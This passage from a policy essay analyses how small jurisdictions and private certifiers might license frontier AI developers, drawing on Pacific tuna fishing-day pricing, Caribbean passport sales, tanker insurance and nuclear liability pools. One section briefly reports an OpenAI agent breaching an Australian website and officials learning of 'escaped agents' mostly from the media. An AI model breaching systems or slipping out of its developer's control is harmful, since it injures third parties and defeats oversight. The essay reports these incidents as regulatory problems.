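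How well the threat of revocation deters developers from choosing a lax certifier depends on how long they would lose their protection from lawsuits. Suppose a developer saves $30 million a year by choosing the laxest certifier, and its protection is worth $200 million a year. If revocation would cost it a year of protection, it gains on average from that choice only if the yearly chance of revocation is below 15 per cent. If another certifier could approve it within three months, it would lose $50 million, and the break-even chance would rise to 60 per cent. The safeguard therefore needs a rule against quick recertification, even for developers that did nothing wrong.

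The threat of revocation also gets weaker as the lax certifier gets more popular. If six of ten frontier developers used the same body, the commission would expose all six to lawsuits by revoking its authority, even if only one had misbehaved. Officials would be reluctant to do that to most of an industry, so developers might feel safer with the most popular certifier. Ball admits that the penalty is blunt and intends it only for serious misconduct, but a race to the bottom would probably involve many small favours before anything that serious came to light.

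His other safeguards deal with conflicts of interest. The commission would audit the certifiers and periodically renew their authority. Certifiers would need to be independent of the industry, although many people with the right skills would come from it. He suggests making certifiers' staff sell their shares in AI companies, keeping recent industry employees off certifiers' boards and limiting how many people with industry experience a certifier may employ. Malta's AI certification scheme had no equivalent to the shared penalty.

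SB 813, a bill introduced in California in 2025, grew out of a similar idea. The original version would have let the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI developers, and would have given certified developers a defence against some claims for injury or property damage.

Ball thinks private bodies can work across borders more easily than governments can. If he is right, they could compete with small licensors. If several large markets accepted an American certifier's reports and none accepted a small licensor's, a developer might prefer the American certifier. A large market could also apply Ball's shared penalty to small licensors. If Gibraltar certified one developer falsely, the market would withdraw recognition from every developer Gibraltar had licensed. With only one or two licensees, though, the penalty would affect at most one other developer.

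### Harm that market access does not reach

An OpenAI agent breached a website in Australia, and it could have done so even if the company had never sold a product there. Australia can make demands on OpenAI because OpenAI wants to operate in the country. It would have had much less influence over a developer with no such plans. Australia also didn't learn of the breach for about three months. The head of the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles cyberintelligence, told a parliamentary hearing that her agency was learning of escaped agents mostly from the media and voluntary conversations, according to Information Age's *'Matter of urgency'*.

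A rule about sales normally applies when a developer releases a model, so it doesn't cover models still in testing or used only internally. The EU's AI Act does not generally treat purely internal use as placing a model on the market. California requires large developers to report on the risks of internal use, which helps somewhat, but the state still relies on the developers' own assessments.

The British committee wants a new regulator with the power to pause high-risk training and tests, according to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. The committee also acknowledges that most of the best models come from American and Chinese companies outside Britain's jurisdiction. Britain could still make a developer's conduct during training a condition of selling there later. A company would have reason to comply if it valued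 the British market more than avoiding the delay. But British inspectors could enter a laboratory in Texas only if the company or the American government let them in.

Criminal law might reach a little further. Australian officials have suggested making it an offence for companies not to take reasonable steps to stop their models from causing harm, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. A prosecutor would not have to show that the developer had sold anything in Australia. But Australia would still need help from abroad to collect a fine from a company with no assets there.

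A copied model is harder to control than one run on its developer's servers. If thieves obtain the weights, they can run the model without the developer's safeguards, and cancelling its licence does not stop them. A market can ask for strong security beforehand, which is probably its most useful measure against theft. Openly released models create a similar problem, because anyone can keep using a downloaded copy after the developer withdraws the original. The British committee noted that Chinese developers are releasing more models this way, and that people adopt them easily because they are cheap.

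Some developers also don't need any particular foreign market. A Chinese company can earn its money at home, and a government can pay for a model that nobody sells. A home state can also protect its companies from a foreign licensor's decision, as Russia did in an unusual case in aviation. In March 2022 Bermuda suspended the safety certificates of more than 700 aircraft flown by Russian airlines, because sanctions had made it impossible to check that they were safe. Russia put many of them on its own register, and the airlines kept flying them, mostly at home. Bermuda had acted responsibly, and other countries could refuse the aircraft, but none of them could ground the aircraft inside Russia.

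Excluding a developer from a market can also hurt customers there more than it hurts the developer. When the United States restricted Anthropic's newest models in June 2026, Australian researchers and companies lost access too, and the Australian Academy of Science complained about this in its *Submission*. If Australia excluded a leading American developer, it would be deliberately cutting off its own businesses. The threat to exclude a developer is more believable when a competitor offers something nearly as good. An official at the Australian defence department told the same hearing that the department could not rely on technology based offshore, "where someone can have a bad day and turn it off".

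Australian agencies therefore want frontier developers to train models in the country, where the government would have what one official called "access and influence". Copyright law is one obstacle, so the government is considering letting AI companies train on copyrighted Australian material in return for payment, while it tightens its safety rules for them.

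## Can small jurisdictions agree not to undercut one another?

Gibraltar, Bermuda and a few other small territories could agree on a shared minimum standard for licensing frontier developers even if no large market had acted, but keeping to it would be difficult.

Suppose five islands agree not to undercut one another, and each licenses two developers that pay $20 million a year apiece. One island then quietly stops enforcing the agreed rules and attracts two developers from its neighbours. This creates a one-in-five chance of a scandal that makes all five islands' licences worthless and costs them that year's fees.

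| | Yearly income if all five comply | Average yearly income if one cheats |
|---|---|---|
| The island that cheats | $40m | $64m |
| The other four together | $160m | $96m |
| All five | $200m | $160m |

A member that breaks the agreement gains $24 million a year on average, and its neighbours lose $64 million. Every member has the same incentive to cheat and knows that the others do too.

The decision to undercut would be even easier for a sixth territory that never signed. It has no AI fees to lose, and a stricter agreement among the five would help it attract developers, who would save more by going elsewhere.

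### Eight Pacific states and their tuna

Some small states have kept an agreement not to undercut one another for well over a decade. The Parties to the Nauru Agreement are the Federated States of Micronesia, Kiribati, the Marshall Islands, Nauru, Palau, Papua New Guinea, Solomon Islands and Tuvalu. About half of the world's tuna for canning comes from their waters, according to their *21st Annual PNA Ministerial Meeting Communique* (2026). Foreign fleets catch much of it and pay for access.

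The eight states began selling that access by the day in 2007, though they took several years to adopt the system fully. They cap the number of days that purse seiners (ships that close a net around a whole school of fish) may fish in their waters, currently at 44,033 a year. They divide the days among themselves and sell them for at least an agreed minimum price. Members can trade days with one another when the tuna move.

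In January 2015, the Parties to the Nauru Agreement (PNA) raised their minimum price for fishing access by a third, to $8,000 a day, as RNZ's *PNA fishing access costs rise* (2015) reported. Companies were already trying to secure days for 2016. The minimum is still $8,000, so it has lost about a quarter of its value to inflation, but many fleets pay well above it.

The members' joint revenue rose from $160 million in 2010 to $502 million in 2024, according to the Republic of Kiribati's *Fishing License Revenues in Kiribati* (2026). Saving Seafood's *PNA Tuna Fishing Nations Agree to Keep Vessel Day Managment Scheme* (2016) reported the group's larger claim that revenue had grown by more than 500 per cent in six years. Growth of that size from $160 million would have brought revenue to more than $960 million, so the group must have started from a much lower figure. A threefold rise seems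 the safer estimate.

Tuna prices also affect what fleets will pay, so the scheme may not account for the whole increase. But Kiribati's accounts show that the scheme made its licence revenue less dependent on the catch. In 2024 the catch in Kiribati's waters fell by 56 per cent, while its licence revenue fell by only 2 per cent, because fleets had paid for days of fishing rather than for the fish they caught.

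Members have cheated, or at least found ways around the minimum. In 2014 the minimum was about $6,000 a day, but ships in joint ventures with member states paid $4,000 and American ships paid $5,500 under a separate treaty. Kiribati charged European Union ships $2,207 in return for $8 million in aid. Ships also logged about 7,700 days that year as "non-fishing" days, which did not count towards the cap, although they probably fished on most of them.

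Kiribati later stopped giving the EU its discount and told EU ships to join the scheme. The EU refused, its fleet left, and talks stalled. In 2023 the EU accepted the scheme as the basis for licensing its ships. Kiribati could wait because other fleets wanted the fishing days and the EU could not move the fish to other waters.

The *PNA Strategic Plan 2026–2030*, from the Parties to the Nauru Agreement, attributes the group's strength to its ownership of the fishery and lists avoiding "internal competition" among its principles. It also says that every member must be better off inside the group than alone, even if some decisions cost that member money. According to Samoa News' *Pacific News Briefs*, the Pacific Islands Forum Fisheries Agency, which serves a wider group of states, likewise thinks Pacific countries have most leverage where they control the resource and access to it.

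Monitoring also helps. Satellites track the ships and every purse seiner carries an observer, so members can count one another's fishing days fairly well. Even so, the group produced its first annual compliance report only recently, almost two decades after the scheme began. The scheme seems to have survived partly because members tolerated some cheating and closed the loopholes gradually. Members of an AI safety agreement could not be so tolerant, since a single badly supervised developer might cause the disaster the agreement was meant to prevent.

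### Five Caribbean states and their passports

Antigua and Barbuda, Dominica, Grenada, Saint Kitts and Nevis, and Saint Lucia sell citizenship to foreigners who invest there or pay the government. For years they competed on price. In 2017 Saint Lucia and Antigua both halved their standard contribution to $100,000, and Saint Kitts opened a temporary route at $150,000.

In 2024 the five Caribbean countries agreed to charge at least $200,000 for citizenship from 1 July, according to The Ritz Herald's *Post-EU, the Caribbean Is the Credible Established Route for Citizenship Programmes*. Applications fell by about a fifth, from 13,113 in 2023 to 10,573 in 2024, so the higher price may have put off some buyers, but most still applied.

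There seem to be no public figures on how often sellers go below the minimum price. Sam Bayat, who founded the Bayat Group and works in the industry, says that one state can blacklist an agent for illegal discounting while a neighbour still works with that agent months later. He gives no names or numbers, but an agent could easily hide a discount by giving part of the commission to the buyer.

The minimum price also left the states free to compete on how carefully they checked applicants. In 2024 Antigua refused 1.7 per cent of applications, Saint Lucia 5.3 per cent and Dominica 6.5 per cent, according to Business Standard's *EU pushes Caribbean nations to end Golden Passport schemes*. Antigua may have had better applicants, but the European Commission thought the low refusal rates, together with short deadlines for decisions, cast doubt on the checks.

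Outside pressure led the states to cooperate on checks as well as price. In February 2023 they agreed six principles with the United States, which included interviewing every applicant, auditing the programmes and taking a common approach to applicants whom another state had refused. In September 2025 they signed an agreement to create a joint regulator, the Eastern Caribbean Citizenship by Investment Regulatory Authority, and all five have since passed the agreement into law. The regulator was due to start work in Grenada in late 2026.

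In February 2026, the American government's financial crime agency withdrew a 2014 warning to banks about Saint Kitts' programme, according to Mondaq's *Why CBI Applications Face Greater Rejection Risk In 2027*. It didn't explain the decision in detail, so the reforms may not have been the reason. But Britain began requiring visas from Saint Lucians the same year, according to Harvey Law Group (2026).

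Since December 2025, EU rules have allowed the bloc to suspend visa-free travel for a country solely because it sells citizenship. On 25 June 2026 the Commission asked all five states to close their programmes by June 2028, as IMI Daily's *ECCIRA and the future of Caribbean Citizenship by Investment programmes* reports. The joint regulator had not yet begun work, so nobody could say whether it would have improved the checks.

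By early December three of the five states had announced that they would close their programmes by January 2030. Grenada had published a proposed timetable with the same end date, and Saint Lucia was still negotiating. Closing meant giving up programmes that had supplied nearly a third of the five states' combined revenue, excluding grants, in 2023. In Dominica, inflows from the programme were about 33 per cent of GDP in 2022, according to International Monetary Fund figures cited in Global Citizen Solutions' *From Competition to Coordination*.

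Hugh Jorgensen, who works on corruption at Transparency International, explained in The Spokesman-Review's *E.U. tells Caribbean nations* that the five Caribbean states were in a weak position because they were mainly selling access to other countries. They could agree on any price for their passports, but the EU decided whether holders could enter Paris without a visa.

The pact did not bind other sellers either. Gulf News' *CBI Index 2026* shows that Nauru and São Tomé and Príncipe sell citizenship outside it, and Times Caribbean's *Caribbean at a Crossroads* (2026) forecast that Saint Vincent and the Grenadines would join the market. Nauru keeps to a minimum price for its fish as a member of the tuna agreement, but it competes freely in selling citizenship.

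### What AI licensors would control

| | Tuna fishing days | Caribbean citizenship | AI licences |
|---|---|---|---|
| What buyers want | Fish | Travel to other countries, among other things | Access to large markets, and the trust of insurers and customers |
| Who controls it | The members | The countries that admit the travellers | Large markets, insurers and customers |
| Can a newcomer offer it? | Only if it has tuna | Yes, while other countries let its citizens in | Yes, if others recognise its licence |
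| Can members see undercutting? | Mostly, by satellite and observers | Only with difficulty | Only by examining inspectors' work |

AI licensors would be in much the same position as the Caribbean states, because any territory can issue a licence. If Gibraltar and Bermuda held to a strict minimum standard, they could not stop a third territory from offering a less demanding licence, and they would lose their licensees to it unless large markets treated the two licences differently.

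The comparison with citizenship sales may be too pessimistic in one respect. The EU objects to selling citizenship at all, so better checks were unlikely to satisfy it. But large markets generally want someone to examine frontier developers, so a group of islands that did this well would offer them something useful.

A group of jurisdictions might also employ a good share of the few people who can test frontier models. A newcomer could not copy that advantage by passing a law, but the group could lose it if testers left for better-paid jobs.

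### Bonds and liability

A shared minimum standard would last longer if a jurisdiction that broke it had to pay. The simplest arrangement is to make each developer post a bond or buy insurance before it gets a licence. An international treaty already requires something similar of tanker owners. A ship carrying more than 2,000 tons of oil as cargo must have insurance against pollution claims, and ports can turn away a tanker that has no insurance certificate.

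An insurer would also examine the developer, with its own money at stake, so a licensor would find it harder to accept a developer that no insurer would cover. But the licensor loses nothing if the developer forfeits its bond, and it can undercut its neighbours by asking for a smaller bond. The jurisdictions would therefore have to agree on the size of the bond and let an outsider hold the money.

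Even a large bond may be too small. After the *Prestige* spill, the tanker treaties made about €172 million available, but Spanish courts later put the damage at more than €1 billion. A $1 billion bond would cover 1 per cent of the damage from a $100 billion AI disaster. The largest developers could pay more than the bond from their own funds, so it would mainly save victims from pursuing those funds across borders.

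The jurisdiction that issues the license could be liable instead, as in space law. A 1972 treaty makes a state pay for damage on the ground from an object launched from its territory, even if nobody was careless. After a Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada in 1978, Canada claimed about C$6 million and the Soviet Union paid C$3 million. Governments that license private launches commonly require the companies to buy insurance, because the state may otherwise have to pay for the damage.

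If the same rule applied to AI, Gibraltar could have to pay for an attack on a Brazilian hospital, which would give its ministers a strong reason to read the inspectors' reports. But as with a ruined reputation, a small government could lose only a small part of what a $100 billion disaster would cost. Bermuda's, for example, collects only a little over $1 billion a year. Developers might even prefer the poorest licensor, because it would have the least reason to worry about a claim it could not pay.

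A deposit would be more believable than unlimited liability. Each island could leave money with a neutral body and forfeit it if an inquiry found that the island had not enforced the floor. In the five-island example, the cheat gained an average of $24 million a year and had a one-in-five chance of exposure, so the deposit would have to exceed $120 million, or three years of an honest island's fees, to make cheating unprofitable. A deposit of that size would deter cheating but would barely help the victims of a very large disaster.

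### One supervisor and one list of refusals

An island can't offer lax inspections if a shared regulator employs the inspectors. The Caribbean regulator can license agents, carry out inspections, fine offenders and revoke licences in all five states. The EU's plan to centralise crypto supervision follows the same reasoning.

A joint body would also use scarce experts better. One shared office could manage with fewer testers than five separate offices because it would not have to build the same tests five times.

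The Caribbean version leaves some room for competition. Each state still runs its own programme and decides whom to accept, and a council of ministers from the five governments oversees the regulator. Bayat objects that politicians whose budgets depend on the sales should not manage the body that polices them. AI licensors could address this by giving the joint supervisor the final decision on each licence and appointing some of its board from countries that earn no fees.

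Small jurisdictions that agreed not to undercut one another would still have little self-interest in protecting outsiders. If five islands would each bear 0.1 per cent of the harm from a disaster, together they would bear only 0.5 per cent. A joint supervisor can stop them from undercutting one another, but it could also set lenient standards for all five.

Sharing refusals is easier than sharing a regulator. Under the new Caribbean rules, an applicant refused by one state generally can't apply to another, and the states share information about withdrawn applications. Pacific states similarly license a fishing boat only if it is in good standing on a regional register. A licensor that refuses an applicant still loses the fee, but a neighbour doesn't collect it instead.

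If a refusal by one member bars a developer from all of them, a developer that might be refused will apply first to the island most likely to accept it, and the stricter islands will never see the application. The members could prevent this by telling one another about each application and letting any member object before a licence takes effect. This would not be much work, because there are so few applicants.

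Shared revocation stops a developer that loses its licence in one jurisdiction from simply getting one in another. It is most useful after a small incident, because after a disaster it comes too late to prevent the harm.

### Sharing the fees

Pacific states also share fishing money. Under the South Pacific Tuna Treaty, the American government pays $60 million a year to the regional fisheries agency, which divides it among the Pacific members. In 2026 one distribution came to $50.42 million, according to Samoa News' *US-Pacific Tuna Treaty vital, as it delivers US$50 million boost* (2026). The agency held back another $1.5 million linked to fishing effort until the year's fishing ended. Most of a member's share therefore doesn't seem to depend on how many American ships it attracts that year.

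If the five islands pooled all their fees and split them equally, an island that took two developers from its neighbours would still receive $40 million. With a one-in-five chance of a scandal, its average income would fall to $32 million, so it would lose $8 million by cheating instead of gaining $24 million. Refusing a $20 million applicant would cost an island only $4 million.

The islands would have to pay inspectors from the pool before dividing the rest among their governments. Otherwise each island would bear the full cost of supervising its own developers but receive only a fifth of their fees, which would give it a reason to inspect as little as possible.

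Pooling removes an island's reason to take developers from its neighbours, but the islands could still relax the floor together to attract developers from outside the group. Suppose a looser floor would attract two more developers and increase the pool from $200 million to $240 million. All five islands would then gain on average if the chance of a ruinous scandal was below one in six.

They could save part of the pool for victims, but if they set aside half of their $200 million a year, they would need ten years to save $1 billion.

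American nuclear operators have a much larger pool because they share liability as well as money. If an accident costs more than one operator's insurance covers, all the others must contribute. The cap on contributions is more than $150 million per reactor, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. This gives each operator a reason to care how its competitors run their plants. If ten AI developers each owed up to $5 billion for one another's disasters, $50 billion would be available. Congress could impose such a rule on nuclear operators because nobody can run an American reactor from abroad, but an island that tried it alone would probably lose both of its developers to other jurisdictions.
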